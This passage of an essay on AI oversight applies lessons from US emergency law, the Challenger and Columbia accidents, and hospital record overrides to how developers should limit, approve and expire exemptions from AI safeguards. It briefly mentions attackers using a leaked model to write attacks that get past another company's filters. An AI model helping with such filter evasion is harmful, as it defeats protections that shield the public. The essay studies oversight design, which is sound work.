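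Ackerman doubts that a modern country could copy Rome, because it would be odd to replace an experienced leader just as a crisis begins. Writing about terrorism after the September 2001 attacks, he proposed making emergencies harder to extend the longer they last. The president could act alone for a week or two at most. A simple majority of the legislature could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later extension 80%, so just over a fifth of legislators could eventually end the emergency by voting against an extension.

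Each vote would force a public debate about whether the state of emergency was still necessary. A president who expected to need the opposition's votes later would also have a reason to use the powers with restraint. Opposition members would hold most of the seats on the oversight committees and see all the documents. After the emergency, they would lead an inquest and publish a report within a year.

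One objection to a ready-made emergency procedure is that it invites people to use it. Justice Robert Jackson warned in 1952 that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies" (quoted in Diamond 2026, *One Emergency After Another*). Ackerman takes this objection seriously, but he thinks attacks will come too often for a country to improvise each time and let the courts repair the damage decades later.

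The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that legal limits bind much in a real crisis. Legislators and judges know less than the executive and can't act as fast, so they usually defer to it. On this view, public opinion and the next election restrain a president more than any statute does.

### Why American emergencies last for decades

The US Congress passed a law in 1976 to make national emergencies temporary, so there is now half a century of evidence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, senators set up a committee in 1972 to study ending the emergency President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. The committee found three more still in force, declared over a banking crisis in 1933, a postal strike in 1970 and a problem with foreign payments in 1971. No process existed for ending any of the four automatically.

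The National Emergencies Act introduced three safeguards, according to POGO, a group that monitors the US government. An emergency would expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could end an emergency at any time without the president's signature. Every six months, Congress would consider whether to end each emergency.

None of these checks has worked as intended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), Congress doesn't routinely hold the six-month reviews. A Senate committee reviewed one emergency twice in the Act's early years, but the Service found no public record of another such discussion until 2005 or 2006. A 1983 Supreme Court decision also took away Congress's power to end an emergency by itself, as the Niskanen Center notes. Congress now needs the president's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto.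 Of 16 attempts to end an emergency by February 2025, only one became law, ending the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023.

Emergencies under the Act still expire after a year, but presidents can renew them by publishing a short notice. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* found at least 48 in force, roughly half of the 91 that presidents had declared under the Act by June 2026 (Brennan Center for Justice, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*). The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranians were holding American hostages in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). Presidents have also renewed the emergency declared after the 2001 attacks 25 years in a row, most recently in September 2026 (Zhang, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026).

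Renewal became routine partly because the president who uses the powers also decides whether to keep them, and doesn't have to persuade anybody. In 2018 the president renewed a separate Iran emergency even though the notice came two months late and the emergency had technically lapsed. Many emergencies are also the legal basis for sanctions on foreign governments and individuals, so a president who wants to keep the sanctions has to keep renewing the emergency unless Congress puts them in an ordinary law.

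This is weaker evidence for Posner and Vermeule than it looks, because the Act never required the president to get anyone else's agreement, the safeguard Rome and Ackerman relied on. In 2019 majorities in both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency stayed in force. If the emergency had needed a majority in Congress to continue, the same votes would have ended it.

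Requiring a legislature's approval isn't a complete answer either. Ackerman observed in 2004 that Israel had been under an official state of emergency since its creation, although its parliament had to renew it at least once a year, by a simple majority. When American senators proposed in 2019 that Congress should have to approve emergencies, the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most of them, though there might be fewer or shorter ones (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). That would be a modest but probably realistic improvement.

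An AI developer can learn most from the Act's current default, which is that an emergency continues if Congress does nothing, as is usually the case. The hospital's exemption should instead end unless someone who didn't grant it decides to extend it.

### A ladder between doing nothing and shutting down

An expiry date limits how long an override lasts, but the override also has to be proportionate to the emergency. For AI models, the idea of *graduated measures*, which run from mild to severe, goes back to the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues, who adapted methods from computer security and earlier work on controlling deployed models. Lawmakers have since taken up the idea in the AI Kill Switch Act, and Gruetzemacher has proposed a similar series of steps for AI systems that resist their operators.

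In the hypothetical hospital case, the ladder might look like this:

| Measure | What the developer does | Who else is likely to suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict single users | Blocks the accounts that used the dangerous phrasing | Perhaps the university security class |
| Slow the service | Caps coding requests per hour, except for safety-critical customers | Businesses that send many requests |
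| Disable a feature | Switches off the code-running function | Everyone who relies on it, including the ambulance service |
| Return to an earlier version | Runs an older model that resists the phrasing | Customers whose products need the newer model |
| Admit only approved customers | Closes the model to everyone who isn't on a list | Most of the public |
| Shut down | Takes the model offline | Everyone |

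O'Brien and colleagues also suggest narrower steps, such as reducing the amount of text a model can work with at once, restarting long sessions, or limiting a model's freedom to set itself new tasks. A developer could also go further than an ordinary shutdown by cutting the power, destroying the model, or keeping it offline until an independent reviewer approves its return.

The engineer doesn't have to try each milder measure before using a stronger one. In one of the paper's scenarios, criminals use a leaked model to write attacks that get past another company's filters, and that company's model starts explaining how to make airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but attackers could break into their accounts, so it takes the model offline immediately. Returning to an earlier version can also fail, since the older model may have the same weakness.

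### When a halt does more harm than the anomaly

Suppose that each hour the code-running function stays on, there is a 2% chance that criminals will use it to get into another hospital and do $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $400,000 an hour. Switching the function off for everyone would prevent this but do $700,000 of harm an hour, mostly because ambulances would arrive late. The engineer should leave the function on unless there is a narrower measure.

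Now suppose the ambulance service has practised planning routes by hand, so a complete halt does only $150,000 of harm an hour. The attack is as dangerous as before, but halting is now clearly better than leaving the function on.

The developer could also switch the function off for everyone except the ambulance service. If this did $100,000 of harm an hour to other customers and left a 0.1% chance of an attack through the exempted account, the expected harm would be $120,000 an hour. This would be better than a complete halt, but only if the ambulance service still controlled its account and intruders didn't have its passwords too.

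These figures can change within the same day. Dispatchers who cope well for an hour may be exhausted by midnight, which raises the harm from the halt even if the attack hasn't changed. Even if a halt was right at three in the afternoon, somebody should compare the two harms again in the evening.

### What to require before an override starts

Whoever orders an override should use the least restrictive measure that is likely to work, so that an engineer doesn't shut down a whole model to deal with twelve bad accounts. But trying each mild measure in turn can waste time while the attack continues. When harm would be fast and permanent, it is better to start with a strong restriction and relax it as the facts become clearer. If the developer ranks the measures and lists the customers to spare in advance, the choice may take a minute or two rather than half an hour.

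The person who acts should also *write down the reasons*. Two sentences are enough at first, one on what happened and one on what the measure should achieve. In June 2026, a written reason would have made it harder for officials to give several different explanations for the order against Anthropic's models. For a halt, the engineer can act first and write the note within 15 minutes. For an override that loosens the rules, the note should come first, because someone who has to explain in writing why a stranger needs an exemption may notice that the story doesn't make sense.

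Loosening a safeguard should take two people. One engineer might fall for a convincing story, take a bribe or give in to an angry executive. The second person should check the request separately and shouldn't report to the first, or the approval will often be a formality. This limit causes the most delay at the start. The second approval may take ten minutes if a qualified colleague is on call, but if everyone else is asleep, the hospital could wait an hour.

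The developer should pay for a second person on call before it considers dropping the two-person rule. Even the Federal Reserve's emergency procedure requires at least two board members when the others can't be reached. If nobody answers, the engineer can still offer any help the ordinary rules allow, and one person should still be able to order a halt.

### The first 72 hours

Staff also need to preserve the evidence, which they can easily destroy while trying to help. If they restart a server or replace the model without saving a copy, nobody may be able to find out what went wrong. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), an early draft published in August with a request for criticism, makes this the first task in its proposed division of roles.

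In the first six hours, the developer would save its logs, record which versions of the model and tests were involved, and document exactly what people asked and what the model answered. Where possible, it would pause access to the affected part of the model. Staff would keep their observations separate from their theories, because the developer has a financial interest in quickly reaching a comforting explanation.

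For the rest of the first day, the developer would test competing explanations, such as whether the model found a new attack or repeated one from its training data that wouldn't work outside the laboratory. In its preliminary report, the developer would state its confidence in each conclusion and record any disagreement among its investigators, but it could not certify its own findings as final. An independent evaluator would have secure access to the evidence. Before the analysis was complete, the evaluator could recommend safeguards or refer the case to an agency that could require them.

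On the second day, outside experts would assess how serious the danger was, and government officials would decide how to respond, which might mean halting the model or warning other developers and foreign governments. Xiyue separates these jobs because technical knowledge isn't enough to decide how much disruption the public should accept for a given reduction in risk. The record would include who made the final decision, when, and on what basis.

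By the third day, customers would have noticed the restrictions and journalists would be speculating about them. The public would be told whether access was paused, who was investigating and when to expect the next update. Technical details would go only to the people who needed them to fix the problem. Anyone who wanted to keep something secret would have to name a specific risk and accept a later review of that decision.

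The division is sensible, especially the separation between diagnosing the problem and deciding what to do. Similarly, in Rome, the people who declared an emergency didn't run it. But making the developer wait for officials before doing anything serious would be far too slow. In the hospital case, attackers could reach dozens of hospitals in a day. The developer should be free to halt its own model in the first few minutes, and officials can decide on the second day whether that was enough.

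Saving evidence shouldn't delay the halt either. The developer can set its systems to copy the logs and the model's settings automatically whenever someone uses an emergency control, which takes almost no time. If staff have to choose, they should stop the attack first. The logs may contain patients' details or customers' secrets, so the developer should limit who can read them and delete them once the reviewers have finished.

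Xiyue argues that the main thing missing is a trusted connection between the developer, the evaluator, the officials and the bodies that oversee them. That seems right, because an evaluator who has to sign a contract and get a security clearance after the incident begins won't start work until after the first day.

### What to require before an override continues

Every override that loosens the rules should have an expiry date, preferably one that the software enforces, so that no engineer has to remember to switch the classifier back on. An expiry date doesn't delay the start of the override, but it may interrupt the hospital's work if nobody arranges an extension in time. A warning an hour before the deadline would help.

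*Renewal by someone else* prevents the problem that ruined the yearly expiry of American emergencies. The new approver needs a briefing, which might take half an hour, but the exemption can stay in force until its deadline while that happens. An AI company has no parliament, but it can copy Ackerman's idea by requiring more independent approval each time. For the hospital's exemption, the rule might be:

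| Total length | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 hours | The incident commander and a second qualified person |
| Up to 24 hours | A safety specialist who wasn't involved in the first decision |
| Up to a week | That specialist and someone from outside the company |
| More than a week | Nobody; the hospital must apply through the ordinary access programme |

People can get around such a schedule by letting the exemption lapse and granting a new one the next morning. To guard against this, Ackerman's plan would still require a large majority for a new emergency soon after the old one expired, and would lower that requirement only gradually. Similarly, a hospital that asks for another exemption within a month should start at the level of approval it had already reached.

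A halt needs a different rule, because its expiry could put a dangerous model back online. If the halt on the code-running function lapsed, criminals might regain the function because a manager missed a message. When a developer's own halt reaches its deadline, it should stay in place, but the decision should pass automatically to a more senior reviewer who has to continue, narrow or end it. Requiring more votes for each renewal would be unwise, since one executive worried about revenue could eventually end the halt.

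A government order to take a model offline can safely expire unless officials renew it and give their reasons. If the developer agrees that the danger remains, it can keep the model offline without an order. If it disagrees, officials should have to make their case again. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for its orders.

Finally, *someone outside the company should review the override by a deadline*, so that the people who made the decision aren't the only ones who judge it. Ackerman's deadline of a year is much too long for AI because the developer may have replaced the model by then. A reviewer could give a short opinion within three days on any severe restriction still in force, and a full report within a month. These reviews don't delay the response in the first hours, but they do take staff away from repairs, so the reviewer should work from the saved evidence as far as possible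 and interview the engineers later.

If the reviewer misses the deadline, an override that loosens the rules should end. A halt is harder to handle, because ending it could be dangerous and continuing it could leave the ambulance service without its planner indefinitely. The developer could appoint a backup reviewer in advance. Until the review is done, the developer could also restore the function for the customers who would suffer most without it, provided they still control their accounts.

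### Turning the service back on

A developer should *state the conditions for restoring service* within a day or so of a halt. "When we have fixed the problem" is a poor condition, because staff under commercial pressure can persuade themselves that they have fixed it, while cautious staff may never be satisfied. A better condition, which anyone can check, is that the posted phrasing and 200 variations of it no longer produce a working attack in a test run by someone who didn't build the fix.

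In the rabies scenario, the company gets a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better defences. It then tests the fix, perhaps with outside experts, before restoring service. In another scenario from the same paper, a company limits requests after people misuse its model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. It lifts the limit only after finding the culprits and adding protections, which takes several months. Some customers couldn't wait that long, which is another reason to exempt safety-critical customers where possible.

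The developer can usually restore service in stages. It might start with the ambulance service, whose staff it can reach by phone, then readmit other established customers, and finally new accounts. At each stage it should spend a few hours checking for signs that the original problem has returned, and be ready to halt service again. Most people get service back later this way, but a second shutdown the next morning would be worse for a business that had just moved its work back.

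If the fix doesn't pass the test, the developer has to decide whether to withdraw the function for good. That decision should go through the ordinary approval process, with enough notice for the ambulance service to buy another planner. The incident commander shouldn't make it by repeatedly extending a temporary halt.

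## How do exceptions become routine, and what prevents it?

An expiry date ends one exemption, but it doesn't stop the developer from granting a similar one next month with slightly weaker checks. If nothing goes wrong, the weaker checks become the usual ones. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to see departures from a rule as acceptable after making them repeatedly without harm. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how she popularised the idea in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

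### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, with the second as a backup. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch either ring.

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem back to 1977. In a test that year the joint opened slightly under pressure, although the design assumed it would close. A NASA engineer wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, didn't think the test showed a significant problem. The shuttle began flying in 1981, and the rings soon started coming back damaged:

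| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a first ring | Nobody raised it at the review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Gas had damaged first rings in two joints | NASA accepted the risk, because Thiokol calculated a maximum loss of 0.090 inches and a ring missing 0.095 inches had sealed in a test |
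| January 1985 | Gas had got past a first ring, and heat had reached the second | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable", and NASA kept flying |
| April 1985 | One first ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and the second had lost 0.032 | NASA imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for each flight |

The original standard allowed no gas to reach the rings. By 1984 NASA accepted a loss of up to 0.090 inches, which left a margin of about 5%. A year later one ring lost nearly twice that, and the shuttle still flew. At each step, people compared the new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design, so no single decision looked like a large departure.

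NASA also made the damage more common while trying to prevent leaks. Technicians tested the seals with compressed air, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. The share of flights with problems in the joints near the nozzle rose from 12% to 56% after NASA raised the test pressure for those joints, and to 88% after a second increase.

### What the paperwork recorded

NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle or end its mission. To fly with such a part, managers had to waive the policy against it. According to the National Academies, they relied mainly on the "retention rationale", the engineers' written argument for keeping the part.

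In December 1982 NASA conceded on this list that the second ring might not hold. The design therefore broke NASA's rule that such systems must have a backup, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, days before the next launch. Yet in later reviews, managers and engineers still cited the second ring as a reason to fly.

The waivers of 1985 left much less of a record. Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, imposed the launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. His superiors apparently didn't know about the constraint, and the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in the briefing documents for any flight.

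In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that a senior NASA engineer wanted old problems off the list. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's staff marked the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

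### Did people at NASA know they were gambling?

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, called the decisions "a kind of Russian roulette". Vaughan disagreed. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes her as saying that the engineers' analysis and the safe return of each flight had led people to sincerely believe it was safe to fly.

In *System Effects*, Vaughan gives three reasons why people didn't recognize the warnings about damage to the space shuttle. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with little or no damage often followed a bad one. Others were weak, like the damage after the record cold of January 1985, because such cold seemed unlikely to recur. The rest were so frequent that they came to look normal. Pressure to keep to the schedule also made it hard to justify a long investigation of a fault the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior officials couldn't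 easily correct these misjudgments, because they depended on the project's own engineers for information.

The main objection is that some people did see the danger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing of a "catastrophe of the highest order" and the loss of human life. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the joint, though he admitted he hadn't told the right people. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended a delay because of the cold, and their managers reversed the recommendation. *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, summarises the commission's harsher view that managers knew or should have known about the hazard and failed to tell senior officials.

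Both accounts may be partly right, since Mulloy could have believed the rings were safe and still kept bad news to himself. But they suggest different remedies. If the problem was a few managers, NASA could solve it by replacing them. It did transfer or retire the managers responsible after 1986, and much the same thing happened again, which is some evidence for Vaughan's account.

Diane Vaughan's account of normalization of deviance explains past accidents better than it predicts the next one. Shuttles came back with unexpected faults after every mission, and most of those faults never hurt anybody. NASA also grounded the shuttles to repair other defects, such as a cracked fuel duct. An AI company that understands normalization of deviance still can't tell which of its many small exceptions will lead to disaster.

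### Columbia, seventeen years later

The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, after insulating foam from its fuel tank hit a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that the decisions about foam followed the same pattern as the decisions about the O-rings.

Foam wasn't supposed to hit the shuttle, but it hit so often that NASA treated the damage as routine maintenance. Staff called a new strike "in-family" if it resembled earlier ones. The Columbia accident board compared this growing body of accepted experience to "an elastic waistband". In October 2002 a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than similar earlier ones and put off the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight.

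When engineers asked for photographs of Columbia's wing in orbit, managers wanted proof that the photographs were needed. This put the burden of proof on the engineers, when their managers should have had to show that the shuttle was safe.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and that 3,233 of them had waivers. More than 36% of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

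*Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* reports that Vaughan wrote most of the chapter comparing the two accidents, so the chapter doesn't independently confirm her theory. But the waiver figures are troubling even without her interpretation.

### Why a run of safe results misleads

Suppose each waiver independently carries a 2% chance of harm. The chance that none of *n* waivers causes harm is then 0.98ⁿ.

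| Number of waivers | Chance that all pass safely | Chance of harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 40 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |

A team that has granted ten waivers will probably have seen no harm and may conclude that the rule was too cautious. Although the risk of each waiver stays the same, the chance that at least one has caused harm grows with each waiver, and by the fortieth it is more than half.

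Ten safe results are weak evidence that waivers are low-risk. Even if each waiver carried a 26% chance of harm, a team would still get through ten safely about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 2%, the team would need 149 safe results in a row.

Suppose an engineer thinks the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1%. After ten safe results, the probability that it is 2% falls from 50% to 45%. That should barely change the engineer's mind, but in practice most people become much more relaxed after ten quiet months.

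The shuttle's record fits these numbers. NASA lost two of the first 113 flights, or just under 2%. It had 24 successes before Challenger and another 87 before Columbia. Three years before Columbia was lost, NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) warned that past success didn't rule out serious problems.

The calculation probably understates the risk, because it assumes that the risk stays the same from one waiver to the next. If each waiver goes slightly further than the last, the first ten are a poor guide to the risk of the eleventh.

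People can also misread the results they have. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers looked only at the temperatures of flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. When the flights without damage are included, three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had damaged rings, compared with all four at 63°F or colder. Challenger launched at 31°F. An AI developer should therefore record every exception, including the uneventful ones, or it will have nothing to compare the bad ones with.

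### Emergency access to patient records

Hospitals have a similar problem with patient records. A records system normally shows staff only the records of patients they are treating, but lets them override that limit in an emergency. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of such a system in Norway and found that staff used the override so often and so widely that it was hardly an exception any more.

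Routine overrides of the limits on access to patient records weaken privacy in two ways. Staff get used to opening records they aren't normally allowed to see, and the log fills up with harmless entries. A nurse who looks up a former husband is hard to find among thousands of colleagues doing their jobs. At a large hospital nobody could check every entry, and even checking a few per cent would be a lot of work.

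But the staff may not have been doing anything wrong. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, Røstad's doctoral thesis, points out that medical care is unpredictable and hard to fit into strict access rules. A patient may change wards at midnight, or a surgeon may want a second opinion from someone in another department. The ordinary rule is bad if doctors need the emergency override to do routine work.

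A high number of exceptions doesn't by itself show whether people have become careless or the rule needs changing. It helps to ask what would have happened if someone had refused. In the hospital, patients might have received worse care, while at NASA, launches would have been late. It also helps to ask whether the reason for the rule still applies. NASA required a backup because a single failed seal could kill the crew, and that was still true in 1986.

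### Are AI developers going the same way?

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI developers are shortening or skipping tests, because the developers decide what to disclose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for example, OpenAI told the institute that it had completed outside testing only after "some period of broad internal use". Employees were therefore using the model widely before outsiders had finished testing it for dangers. Internal use can be dangerous too, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

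OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so its competitors may be no better. One late test doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against one.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided promises to pause unilaterally if their models came close to dangerous limits. Some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Reviewers for the institute's index complained of a "moving goalpost", and one thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

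Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have since said they could support a pause. But they want several well-funded companies, including some in China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to go first, and the proposals don't define what would start or end a pause.

The companies justify this by citing competition and the need for flexibility. An Anthropic executive said that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators. Under its old policy, Anthropic would stop training past a single threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. A board member preferred more flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

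These are serious arguments, and a standard of certainty is almost impossible to meet. Anthropic also changed its rule in public and explained why, whereas Mulloy's superiors never heard about his waivers. A company that expects to break a promise is more honest if it withdraws the promise first. So normalization of deviance only partly describes these changes.

The companies relaxed their pledges just as their models were becoming powerful enough for the pledges to matter, and that timing does look familiar. According to a critique of NASA's recovery after the Columbia accident, published by SpaceRef, people learn that "nothing is mandatory" when mandatory achievements turn into "goals" under pressure. An engineer who has watched the company drop its best-known safety promise may not take a rule about classifier exemptions very seriously.

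### Counting the exceptions

After the Columbia accident, NASA reviewed its waivers one by one. Kelly (2005), in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers*, reports that the number fell from nearly 6,000 to about 500. Many of the waivers were duplicates or covered parts that no longer flew, so the shuttle didn't become safer in proportion to the cut. But managers could keep track of 500 waivers, which nobody could do with 6,000.

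A count doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the risks. In August 2005, some members of the panel that had checked NASA's reforms still saw "smugness substituting for knowledge" (Kestenbaum, 2005, *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*).

Every three months, an AI developer could publish how many overrides that loosen the rules people requested, how many it granted, how long they lasted and how many it renewed. It wouldn't have to name the customers. If it granted every request, the second approval was probably a formality. Staff might be tempted to improve the figures by relabelling exceptions as ordinary access, so an outsider should check the published figures against a sample of the logs.

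### A budget for exceptions

A developer could limit the number of exceptions, much as many software companies limit outages with an *error budget*. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops releasing new features and works on reliability. Without a limit agreed in advance, product managers would tend to win the argument over whether to keep releasing features.

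For safety exemptions, the developer could start from the total risk it is willing to accept. If each exemption carries a 2% chance of harm and the developer will accept at most a 10% chance over the year, it can grant five, because a sixth would raise the risk to 11%. If each carries a 0.1% chance, it can grant 105. Because the limit depends so heavily on the risk estimate, somebody who doesn't want more exemptions should make that estimate.

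A method for outages may not work for safety. Staff usually notice an outage within minutes, but the harm from a skipped test may take months to appear. A team could also start to treat its five exemptions as an allowance to use up by December.

Reaching a limit of five exceptions should send the next request to a more independent approver and start a review of the first five. Refusing the sixth request automatically would be absurd, since it might come from a hospital in the middle of an attack. Halts shouldn't count towards the limit, because that would give the engineer on duty another reason to hesitate before switching something off.

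### When the same exception keeps coming back

*NASA Internal Memo From Wayne Hale* (Hale, 2005) describes how Hale, then deputy manager of the shuttle programme, judged waivers after the Columbia accident. He first asked whether staff could bring the part back into line with the rule. If that wasn't practical, he wanted technical evidence that the part was safe, at least for a limited time. Finally, he asked whether the rule itself was too strict or out of date.

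Hale wrote that the rule was "very seldom" the problem, though he also complained that some requirements were bureaucratic or obsolete. He found that before the Columbia accident, managers had granted too many waivers that lasted for the life of the programme, and too many that were justified only by the schedule. The Norwegian hospital records, however, suggest that a rule can be wrong every day. A developer shouldn't assume in advance that the problem is the rule, or that it is the exceptions.

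A developer that keeps making the same exception should have to either change the rule through the ordinary process or stop making the exception. A simple policy would be to require this decision after the third exception of the same kind within three months. Suppose three hospitals ask the developer to lift its classifier so that their staff can analyse intruders' commands, and all three requests turn out to be genuine. The developer should then retrain the classifier or give registered hospitals standing access. If a product team has skipped the same safety test three times to meet a launch date, it should have to run the test.

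Without such a policy, exceptions can continue through routine renewal, as American national emergencies do. But a deadline can produce a decision that exists only on paper. Thiokol's engineer asked NASA to close the O-ring problem because someone wanted old problems off the list, and the joint was no safer afterwards. Someone other than the person who wanted the problem closed should test the developer's solution.

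### Reviewers who gain nothing from the exception

The Columbia board wanted to take all authority over waivers away from the shuttle programme. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," according to the journalist Graham Warwick. The shuttle's managers had to think about cost and schedule as well as safety, so they had a reason to see a waiver as harmless.

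The board's model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme. A submarine programme manager can't change a safety requirement without the approval of two other bodies, one that controls the technical requirements and one that checks compliance. The Navy grants few waivers.

The board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups flew different rockets for different customers, so the checks may explain only part of the difference.

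*Backstop* (Morring, 2005) reports that NASA followed the advice and made its chief engineer responsible for granting waivers across the agency. This was an improvement, although the chief engineer still worked for NASA.

The harder problem is keeping reviewers independent. After Challenger, the Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with its own money and direct authority over safety staff throughout NASA. Vaughan explains that NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety staff at each centre still got their money from the programmes they were checking. By 2003 one person held at least three safety posts and was in effect reviewing their own work.

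AI companies have the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. Companies could instead pay into a shared fund and let someone else choose the testers. Inside each company, the people who review exceptions should have a budget that the product team can't cut, and their bonuses shouldn't depend on the launch. They should also see all the team's exceptions together, because a tenth exception may look reasonable to someone who hasn't seen the other nine.
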